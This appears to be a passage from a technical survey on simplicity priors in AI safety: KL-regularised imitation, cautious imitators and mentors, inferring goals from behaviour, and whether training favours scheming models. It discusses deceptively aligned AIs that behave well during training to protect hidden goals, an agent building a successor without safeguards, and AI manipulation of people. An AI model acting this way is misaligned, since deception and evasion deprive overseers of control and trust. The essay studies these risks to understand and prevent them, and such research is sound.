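The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can use a small budget to redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour, which is one part of the argument. The theorem also relies on "maximise U" being a short description, even if the resulting actions are complicated. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, because silence is simple whether or not it is the best way to earn reward.

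### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with a more cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), under the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This imitator ranks hypotheses about the human and considers a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, it asks the human what to do.

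For example, suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it takes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If a single serious hypothesis rules out an action, the imitator never takes it on its own. After a new event, the partner hypotheses in the proof may predict a strange action with certainty, but the ordinary hypotheses still give it a low probability, so the imitator is unlikely to take it without asking for help.

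Let w be the prior weight of the true description of the human. If α is below δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true description stays on the serious list forever. In that case, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, so an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the human. A limit on the divergence from the imitator therefore also limits the divergence from the human, and the agent will never do anything the human would never do.

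Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that the imitator's requests for help become rare. The sum over all time steps of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so this probability can exceed 10% at only a finite number of steps. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake. Their theorems don't assume this, which matters for an agent whose mistakes are permanent.

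They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants a particular mix of them over time. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly follow some other mix. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses about the travel agent. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any run.

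The imitator asks far more often with a universal prior. If the human takes a million bits to describe, α has to be below 2^(−1,000,000). The hypothesis "the same until this step, then do something different" needs only a few dozen extra bits to specify the step, so it easily gets onto the serious list. Another such hypothesis predicts a different action, so the minimum probability for every action falls to zero and the imitator asks. It would keep asking at practically every step for an astronomically long time. The travel example avoids the problem because none of its hypotheses includes a switch.

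A useful version therefore needs a narrower set of hypotheses that still contains the true one, and nobody knows how to build such a set for a system like a language model. Training several imitators and taking the minimum of their predictions might be a start. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the imitators cover all the relevant possibilities.

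### Making new events look dangerous

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the same kind of hypothesis as a safeguard in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent maximises expected reward with a universal prior. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. When a simple event E happens for the first time, the agent still gives some weight to hypotheses in which everything is the same until E and the reward is −L for ever after, because no past data could have refuted them. These hypotheses lower the agent's predicted value, and whenever it falls to −1 or less, a trusted mentor takes over. The mentor can be a person or another AI system, and needs to know only a safe action, not how to recognise every dangerous one.

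If these hypotheses have a combined weight of q, the agent's predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With 20 extra bits, q is about one in a million, so an L of about 2.1 million is enough to trigger the mentor. In general, the agent will never be the first to bring about an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant. Events that a mentor has already caused many times gradually become available to the agent as well.

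The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a period, to learn what works. The probability that it begins such a period at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps.

They also limit how often the safety trigger can fire. The expected number of steps at which it does so is at most

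L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where γ sets how much the agent values later rewards and w is the prior weight of the true environment. With an L of 2.1 million, a γ of 0.99 and an environment that takes a million bits to describe, the limit is about 10¹⁴ steps. The real number could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't promise that an agent with a useful level of caution would often act on its own.

The agent is uncomputable, and the paper contains no experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the dangerous event themselves, even when they take over partway through something the agent began. They add that the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard, and a mentor who then takes control of the original could be powerless to stop the successor.

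### Does the theorem matter for real models?

The main objection is that language models are not Solomonoff reasoners. Cohen and colleagues accept this but reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it might also appear in real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. But the theorem assumes an imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. A real model might give almost no weight to a sudden switch in behaviour, and the penalty would then work better than the theorem suggests. It might also give such a switch far too much weight, because internet text is full of abrupt changes of speaker, topic and style.

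The failure also requires an agent that can find behaviour that uses little of the KL budget. In the experiment, a single trainable layer on top of a fixed model chose the teacher's words, and the only such behaviour it found was silence. The experiment covered one setting and one older model, and the result was rude but harmless. More convincing evidence would come from a stronger model that pursued a complicated goal within a small KL budget, in a situation with enough human data to measure how improbable its behaviour was.

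In a LessWrong thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In both cases, an optimiser searches for the largest effect within a small distance of something normal. The reader suggested also checking whether a summary of the agent's behaviour looks normal, since a text can consist of likely tokens and still be strange as a whole. Nobody in the thread had tested this.

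Another reader pointed out that the approach works only until someone wants an AI system to do something people can't. A system that found a cure for malaria would probably take steps no human would have taken, although people could easily recognise and reward the result. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance, and they aim for a system somewhat better than people without being catastrophic. The mentor scheme has the same limitation, because the agent cannot distinguish good new events from bad ones. If no mentor can reach a certain level of performance, and a short program can recognise that level, a large enough L keeps the agent from reaching it too.

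## Can an agent's goals be found by taking the simplest explanation of its behaviour?

An AI system that stays close to human behaviour also copies human mistakes. Developers might prefer a system that infers what people want from their behaviour and then pursues it more skilfully than they do. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Most versions assume that people choose the best action apart from random mistakes, so they treat people's systematic mistakes as preferences.

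The method therefore has to infer both what a person wants and how those wants lead to actions, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Solomonoff induction deals with competing hypotheses by giving shorter ones more weight, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the shortest combination generally won't contain the person's real goals.

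### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In their setting, a reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, and a policy π picks one action in every state. A planner p is a function that turns any reward function into a policy. All of the person's skill and biases belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy if

p(R) = π.

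Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

Suppose someone is offered cake every morning and evening, and their choice doesn't affect later offers. They refuse it in the morning and eat it in the evening. A friend might say they want to avoid cake but give in when tired. The table shows the friend's explanation and four others.

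| Account | Refuse, morning | Eat, morning | Refuse, evening | Eat, evening | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to avoid cake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks the best action in the morning and the worst in the evening |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards, refuses in the morning and eats in the evening |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Always picks the best action |
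| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Always picks the worst action |
| Wants cake | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Picks the worst action in the morning and the best in the evening |

All five produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the three in the middle degenerate, and every policy has a version of each:

- (p_π, 0) combines a planner that outputs π whatever the reward with a reward of zero everywhere.
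- (p_g, R_π) combines a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- (−p_g, −R_π) negates both parts of the greedy pair. The negative of a planner is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so the two minus signs cancel.

On the greedy account, the person never makes a mistake, because everything they did was what they wanted to do, while on the indifferent account they don't want anything.

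### Why the degenerate pairs are among the shortest

Every compatible pair contains a program for the policy, since we can run the planner on the reward function and read off the result. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + O(1).

The degenerate pairs are close to this minimum because a few lines of code can turn a program for π into any of them. The indifferent planner needs an instruction to discard its input. The greedy pair needs a test of whether an action is the one π would take, and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. If the policy takes a billion bits and these conversions take 300 bits in total, each degenerate pair is within 300 bits of the shortest compatible pair.

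The result depends on the reference machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict it to programming languages in which the conversions add at most c bits. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition for a small c.

Their claim that a reasonable pair is longer is a conjecture. By "reasonable" they mean that it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. Since the pair determines the policy, the chain rule implies that the pair is longer than the policy by whatever information it adds. Given a list of states and actions, the cake eater's policy takes two bits, one for each state. The friend's account takes three, one for which action the person prefers and two for whether they follow that preference in each state, and the extra bit can't be inferred from behaviour.

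For a real person, the account would also have to separate preferences from biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account has to specify how much of each price was due to bias. The policy already includes the observed prices but not this division, so specifying it makes the account longer.

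Armstrong and Mindermann argue that different people draw this line in different places. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which answers are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can affect the values people report. This is good evidence that a reasonable account contains information that the policy lacks, but it doesn't show how much. Choosing among a million equally reasonable accounts would take only 20 bits. Defining what makes an account reasonable might take far more, and nobody has such a definition.

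They also point out that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes. This is weaker evidence, because a short program can exist without anyone finding it. But even if the conjecture were false, the reasonable pair would only be about as short as the degenerate ones, because it can't be much shorter.

### A goal and its opposite

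The table's last row negates the friend's account. The person now wants cake but can't bring themselves to eat it in the morning. To get from either account to the other, a program needs only two minus signs, so for any compatible pair,

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

The universal prior therefore gives the two accounts similar weights, and no observation of behaviour can change the ratio between them. This result doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is more worrying in practice because an AI system that adopted the negated reward would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

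Adding a penalty for running time doesn't solve the problem. The indifferent planner only has to run the policy. The greedy planner would normally have to run the policy once for every possible action, but if it can read the reward function's code, it can detect the function's special form and run the policy only once. Limiting the length of the planner alone still allows the greedy pair, and limiting the length of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent one. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and reward function to have similar lengths, but a pair could meet that requirement with a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

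### What a wrong reward function can cost

A policy's regret is how much less reward it is expected to earn than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues. By this theorem, if the true reward function could be anything, any policy an AI system follows will have at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function.

Suppose the system makes a single choice between two actions. Its largest possible regret is 2, when it takes an action worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always takes the same action, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward in that case is 0 and the best action is worth 1, so its expected regret is 1, half the maximum. It can't do better without knowing something about the reward.

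The ambiguity also makes manipulation hard to define. Suppose an AI system shows someone manipulative advertisements and the person buys the product. One explanation is that the person is still rational and now wants the product. Another is that they still want what they wanted before, but the advertisements have overridden their planning. Both fit everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even a system with the right reward function could gain by taking control of a person who plans badly, because self-determination has no value in the formalism.

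They conclude that the system needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong.

### Restricting the planner

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better actions more often. If choices have no later effects, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to e^(βR(s,a)), where β measures how reliably the person follows the reward. Someone who refuses cake 73% of the time then satisfies

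β · (R(refuse) − R(eat)) = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

If β is positive, they prefer to refuse, and if it is negative, they prefer to eat but tend to choose the worse action. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and researchers get an answer by assuming that β is positive. This very mild normative assumption is enough to rule out the reversed preferences. Assuming that people are noisily rational is much stronger, and it can give wrong answers when they repeat the same mistake.

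Evans and colleagues relaxed the assumption of rationality in 2015 by listing specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferring them together with the preferences. A later approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Another idea is to treat biases as the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't.

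Identifiability theorems, which establish when behaviour determines a reward function, also need a restriction on the planner. In 2016 Amin and Singh distinguished two sources of ambiguity for optimal agents. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the best behaviour. The second disappears if researchers can watch the agent act optimally in enough different environments. If the planner is unknown, more environments don't help, because (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in all of them. Any theorem that determines the sign of a reward from behaviour must therefore exclude one of the two planners by assumption.

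### Looking inside the agent

The theorem covers only what can be inferred from a policy, so evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions might help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only two particular cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and believe, based on his confidence, that he probably will. Her reward function in the second case is the exact negative of that in the first.

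They then imagine reading Alice's algorithm. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The code seems to settle the question, if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. The variables in a brain have no labels, so neuroscientists would have to work out what each signal represents.

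This is a promising reply for artificial agents, because researchers can read and alter every parameter of a neural network. If some internal quantity tracks how much money Alice will win, and raising it artificially makes her more likely to call, that favours the first account. Internal evidence therefore reduces the need for normative assumptions, but researchers still have to decide which parts of the mechanism count as goals and which as planning errors.

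### Agents and devices

Researchers can also ask the more modest question of whether describing a system in terms of goals is efficient at all. A long table that lists a randomly chosen action for each observation is almost always incompressible, like most strings. The forum post *Goals and short descriptions* suggests that goal-directed policies differ from such tables because a training procedure and a reward function can describe them more briefly. Compressibility isn't enough to make a policy goal-directed, since "always take the first action" also has a very short description but pursues no obvious goal.

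In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A device description maps inputs to outputs, while an agent description states a goal and leaves a planner to choose the actions. They note that the two are about equally simple for a thermostat. For AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game go, a device description is a long list of weights, whereas the goal of winning at go can be stated briefly.

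Their method averages the probability of the observed actions over all devices, giving M_d, and over all goals, giving M_g. With equal prior weight on the two kinds, the probability that the system is an agent is

M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tested this on a triangle that an experimenter steered around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one particular balloon of the four, and took a best action with probability 1 − ε. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each probability for six paths, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

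| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours the agent explanation by about 900 to one. The path with a change of target favoured it only because the team used a version of the model that allows goals to switch. When the model did not allow switching, the agent score was 92.1, and the device explanation scored better.

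These verdicts match common sense, but they depend on the short list of goals. Orseau and colleagues propose, in principle, using the universal prior for both devices and goals. The possible goals then include a reward for doing whatever the system did, so any deterministic device also has an agent description that is only slightly longer. Conversely, the device mixture contains a program that plans for any given goal. Neither kind of description can then be favoured by much. Penalising devices for running time would restore a difference, but Orseau and colleagues warn that everything might then look like an agent, because agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning. They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal to compensate.

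The method's planner maximises, but this does not fully remove the negation problem. The method gives equal weight to every ε from 0 to 1, and an agent with ε near 1 almost always avoids the best action. When there are only two actions and neither has later effects, the formula treats a goal and its negative identically. If someone eats cake on nine days out of ten, wanting cake and wanting to avoid it both give the observed choices a probability of 1/110. Limiting ε to values below one half would fix this, but would again amount to assuming that the person tends to do what they want. In the grid, which has four moves, the symmetry is only partial because an agent that avoids the best move still has three others to choose from.

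*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure of how far a system can be seen as optimising a goal, and it applies to any variable in a causal model. The measure has been tried only in small experiments. Uniformly random behaviour gets the lowest score. The scale has a similar symmetry, since the score rises when a policy reliably earns either more or less utility than random behaviour would.

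### Goals that are simpler than the behaviour they explain

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed a measure that penalises contrived goals. Leaving aside the agent's beliefs about its environment, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U such that every policy that does at least as well on U has a complexity of at least

C(U) + g.

Here C counts running time as well as length. If it counted only length, "find the best policy for U" would always be a short program, and g could never exceed a constant. A reward for doing whatever π does is about as complex as π, so it gives a g of about zero. Winning at go gives a large g, because the rules are short but playing well takes either a lot of search or many weights.

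This measure avoids the negation problem. A go player who usually wins does not count as having the goal of losing, because very simple policies lose at least as often. However, the measure equates having a goal with being good at achieving it, so it can miss what a badly biased person wants. It also has no experimental test. Showing that g is large requires proving that no simple policy does as well, and lower bounds of this kind are very hard to prove.

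### Utility as a code

John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed that any expected utility maximiser can be described as making the world easier to encode. For a utility function u over a finite set of world states, define a distribution M₂ by

P(X | M₂) ∝ 2^(u(X)).

An efficient code for M₂ uses log₂(1/P) bits for a state with probability P. Suppose a finished house has utility 3, a half-built one has utility 2, and a pile of timber and a burnt ruin each have utility 1. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so they take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the code by one bit, so a builder who maximises expected utility also minimises expected code length.

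If M₁ is the distribution of outcomes that the agent's actions bring about, the expected code length is

H(M₁) + KL(M₁‖M₂),

the unpredictability of the outcome plus its distance from M₂. Wentworth reads this as two aims, to make the world more predictable and to make it resemble a particular model. The result is a mathematical equivalence, so it needs no experiment.

The description length here is measured with a code built from the agent's utility function, so it is not Kolmogorov complexity. For an agent that liked random noise, noise would have a short code. One commenter objected that the compression can be tiny. If an agent dislikes a quarter of 2¹⁰⁰ equally sized possibilities and avoids them all, the number of bits needed to specify a state falls only from 100 to 99.58.

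The equivalence gives u and −u opposite codes, so it distinguishes them once we know which one the agent maximises, but it provides no way to find that out from behaviour. An agent that usually leaves houses in ruins may be good at minimising code length under one code or very bad at minimising it under the other.

### Regulators

*The Algorithmic Regulator* tries to infer a model and an objective from what a system does to its surroundings. It treats the world W and the regulator G as programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Let a be the complexity of the world's output when the regulator is on, b its complexity when the regulator is off, and

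Δ = b − a.

A regulator is good if Δ is positive, as when a thermostat turns an erratic temperature record into a nearly constant one. The information that the two programs share is M(W:G) = K(W) + K(G) − K(W, G), and the paper counts any positive amount as a model of the world. Its main theorem limits the probability of a particular pair, given the output with the regulator on:

P(W, G) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:G)) · 2^(−Δ),

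where C is a constant. The derivation first gives each pair a probability of about 2^(a − K(W, G)), by the coding theorem. The world's program can generate the output with the regulator off, so K(W) is at least about b. Substituting this gives the bound, after dropping a factor of 2^(−K(G)). The paper concludes that a large Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator has little information about the world.

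This conclusion is too strong. Suppose the world prints zeros while someone holds down a switch, and 500 random bits otherwise. A regulator that always holds down the switch has a program of perhaps a dozen bits, so it can share at most about a dozen bits with the world, yet Δ is close to 500. The dropped factor matters because M(W:G) cannot exceed K(G) by more than a constant. With the factor restored, the bound is roughly 2^(−Δ) for every pair, even if the two programs have nothing in common. The argument works better when we know that the regulator is complex, because the pair can then have a short joint description only if the regulator shares a lot with the world.

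The paper also derives an objective for the regulator. By the coding theorem, the output with the regulator on is about 2^Δ times as probable under the universal prior as the output with it off, so the regulator behaves as if it were minimising the complexity of the output. The paper presents this objective as a way to represent the behaviour and does not claim that the regulator calculates it. It illustrates the theory with a home thermostat and suggests estimating Δ with an ordinary data compressor, but reports no experiments.

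Negation is not a problem here, because the definition requires a good regulator to make the output simpler. But this definition gives every good regulator the same objective. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees and one that holds it at 5 both produce a nearly constant record, so their values of Δ could be almost equal, even though the difference in temperature matters a great deal to the people in the room.

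## Does a bias towards simplicity favour honest or deceptive models?

Training only rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model may do well in training because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it is trying to gain power later for a goal they did not intend. Researchers call the second case scheming. If both kinds of model earn the same reward, the inductive bias of training determines which kind developers get. The networks in earlier sections favoured simple functions, so it matters which kind is simpler.

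### The argument from simple goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that the schemer is simpler. He assumes that training is varied enough that every successful model fully understands what its developers want. For example, one game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand edge, but developers can fix this by moving the coin. After enough such corrections, three kinds of model remain:

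- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal written into its parameters.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer instead, such as "find out what these people want and do it".
- A deceptively aligned model has some long-term goal of its own, such as collecting gold coins for ever. It works out that it should behave well for now, so that training doesn't change it before it can pursue that goal freely.

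Hubinger then treats a model as three components, whose complexities add up:

K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(search procedure) + K(goal).

All three kinds of model have to understand the world and plan well, so he takes the first two terms to be the same for each. The internally aligned model must specify the developers' goal in full, and the corrigibly aligned one needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every situation. The schemer can have whichever long-term goal is shortest to describe. If the developers' goal becomes more complicated, the two aligned models need longer descriptions, but the schemer doesn't, because it can work out what the developers want from its world model when needed instead of storing it.

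If the probability of a model is proportional to 2^(−length), with length in bits, a deceptive model that is 10 bits shorter than an honest one is 1,024 times as probable. Hubinger's best guess is that training favours deceptive models by default, but he doesn't know by how much. He thinks developers might overcome a 10-bit disadvantage with something like an ensemble of models, but might have to redesign training to overcome one of 10,000 bits.

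The calculation assumes that training ends at much the same solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger also considers the case where the route matters, and he still expects deception there, because making the model's existing goal long-term is a small change that immediately improves performance. This argument doesn't depend on the deceptive model having a short description.

### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a related argument that doesn't involve simplicity. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each episode (one run of the task). To do well without scheming, a model has to want coins in the current episode, reward, or something that closely tracks them. But almost any goal that extends beyond the episode could motivate scheming. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so according to the argument, SGD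 will probably select a schemer.

This conclusion follows only if SGD is about equally likely to select each individual model. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Bob's town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food, knowing this ratio doesn't help much. SGD might still select an honest model even if schemers vastly outnumber honest models. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every honest one, and each training step could halve the number of candidates, 100 steps would be enough to select the honest goal, and large training runs may take more than a million. But this assumes that something in training favours the honest model, such as slightly better performance.

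Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument: so many goals could lead to scheming that we should take the possibility seriously until someone finds a good reason to expect training to avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 example problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training data. Almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly every new problem, yet the trained network generalised.

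Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on other data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training scores but were right less than 53% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training from a similar region of parameter space reached 98.5%.

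### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or parameter settings rather than functions, because many programs or settings can compute the same function. For instance, a program that draws a straight line has countless variants that differ only in their comments or other unused text.

To see the difference, suppose a 100-bit rule generates 1,000 yes-or-no training labels, and there are N new inputs. The new inputs can be labelled in 2^N ways, so functions that memorise the training data and then do anything at all outnumber the rule by 2^N to one. But a program that lists the training labels and then N arbitrary ones takes about 1,000 + N bits. The total weight of all such programs is

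2^N · 2^(−(1,000 + N)) = 2^(−1,000).

The rule has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as all the memorising programs together, however large N is. A counting argument over programs therefore predicts generalisation, as long as the rule is shorter than the list of training labels.

One of the essay's authors replied that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed size and running time rather than searching over programs of different lengths, so results about programs may not apply. Hubinger said that he had used programs only to show where the reasoning went wrong, and that other formalisms were available. The experiments on random networks support him on this narrower point, but they don't show whether scheming models take up a large share of parameter space.

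The same method gives a better version of the counting argument for scheming. In a prefix code, the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, so a large number of goals cannot by itself produce a large total weight. Let h be the number of bits needed to specify the honest goal, e the number of extra bits a schemer needs for everything except its goal, and q the total weight of the goals that would motivate scheming. Then

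weight of schemers / weight of honest models = q · 2^(h − e).

If h is 20 bits, q is 1/4 and e is 5 bits, schemers are 8,192 times as probable as honest models. If e is 30 bits instead, honest models are 4,096 times as probable as schemers.

One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay made the same connection informally, arguing that "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and that if nothing specifies the rest, random bits will fill the gap, usually with some other goal. On this view, counting and simplicity are two ways of making one argument. The calculation is coherent, but its result depends entirely on h, e and q, and we can't determine any of these by counting goals.

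*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a more general objection to counting. It argues that "a random goal" has no definite meaning unless we know how training selects goals. The post illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer depends on how we pick the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

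A reader replied that a real network has a definite set of possible parameter settings, and that only a tiny fraction of the superintelligent ones would be friendly. The post's author responded that perhaps almost none of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs reliably. Both accept that selection matters, but they disagree about how much a count should influence us before we understand how selection works.

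### How much does a simple goal save?

Carlsmith tries to put a limit on the saving. Hubinger measures the complexity of a model's algorithm by the length of the code needed to reproduce it in a language such as Python, so the result depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to measure it by how many of the network's parameters the algorithm uses. This avoids choosing a language, but he doesn't give a precise way to count those parameters.

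Consider a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complicated as honesty. If it knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

Even this estimate is probably too high, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and helpfulness to imitate them. The relevant measure is therefore the conditional complexity of the goal given the world model. Carlsmith's example is *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. It may be a more complicated concept than pleasure, but a model that already has both concepts might need hardly any extra parameters to pursue one instead of the other.

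Suppose the model's goal is a pointer to one of its concepts. With 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), 50 bits are enough to give each one a number. If each bit takes one parameter and the honest goal has a pointer of about average length, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith therefore considers the advantage very small. He adds that we have no particular reason to think complicated concepts need longer pointers than simple ones.

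But whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith suggests that simplicity may help a model earn reward by freeing parameters for other uses, in which case 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter. Or SGD may favour simple models regardless of reward. If a model's probability is then proportional to 2^(−length), saving 50 bits makes it 2⁵⁰ times as probable, which is decisive if the models are otherwise equal. Carlsmith declines to assume this relationship, and the experiments that found something like it measured whole functions in small networks, not pointers to goals.

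Small differences in performance can outweigh even this advantage. Suppose scheming lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.1% on each of a million training examples. In a Bayesian calculation, the schemer's weight then falls by a factor of

0.999^(−1,000,000) ≈ 2^1,443,

so it loses 1,443 bits. To cancel a 50-bit advantage, the loss in probability would have to be only about 0.0035% per example. Hubinger's argument therefore needs schemers to perform almost exactly as well as honest models. He gives a reason to expect this, which is that a schemer always uses everything it knows about what its developers want, whereas a model with a faulty pointer may know better and still do the wrong thing.

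### Would training keep the simplest goal?

If simplicity alone determined a model's goal, developers should expect some strange goals. Carlsmith imagines that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal, in which case SGD would produce a model with that goal even if it were trained only to collect gold coins. He doubts this would happen, because most accounts of scheming involve a goal connected with training, such as acquiring gold indefinitely.

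A defender of the argument could plausibly say that training makes familiar goals simpler to represent or pursue. But the same effect would make the honest goal simpler too, because what developers reward is one of the most prominent features of training.

A strong preference for simple goals also weakens the motive for scheming. A schemer plays along in training partly to stop SGD from changing its goal. If SGD keeps replacing goals with simpler ones anyway, playing along can protect only a goal that is already the simplest available. Hubinger responded that a model might still reason that it has some chance of being the one the inductive biases favour. Carlsmith didn't see why a model would believe this if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest.

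### A simple goal in a complicated model

In his calculation, Hubinger assumes that schemers and honest models differ only in their goals. But a schemer also has to recognise that it is in training, see why good behaviour serves its goal, and notice when to stop behaving well. Hubinger replies that a general planner can already do this, so the extra steps take more computation but no more parameters. Carlsmith thinks they may need more parameters, especially if the model is a collection of overlapping habits rather than a planner with a separate place for its goal. They disagree about the size of e in the formula above. Hubinger puts it near zero, but a few dozen bits would be enough to cancel the saving from a shorter pointer.

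Belrose and Pope doubt that models have a separate place for a goal. Keeping the goal separate is inefficient, because the model has to retain information that would be useful only for other goals. In their view, training produces many habits suited to particular situations, and "goal" is a convenient name for the pattern they form.

They add that even an explicit internal objective may have little effect on what a system is really trying to do. For example, a hospital planner might ask a language model for several surgical plans, score them with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice suit, and pick the one with the lowest risk. With more candidates, it would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits, because that isn't what the classifier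 learned to reward.

This is a good argument against inferring dangerous plans merely from the presence of a scoring function. It applies less strongly to a future model that pursues long-term projects and represents their aims explicitly, as people do. Carlsmith points out that people often explain their actions by such aims. For example, someone might say they bought a plane ticket because they want to visit New York.

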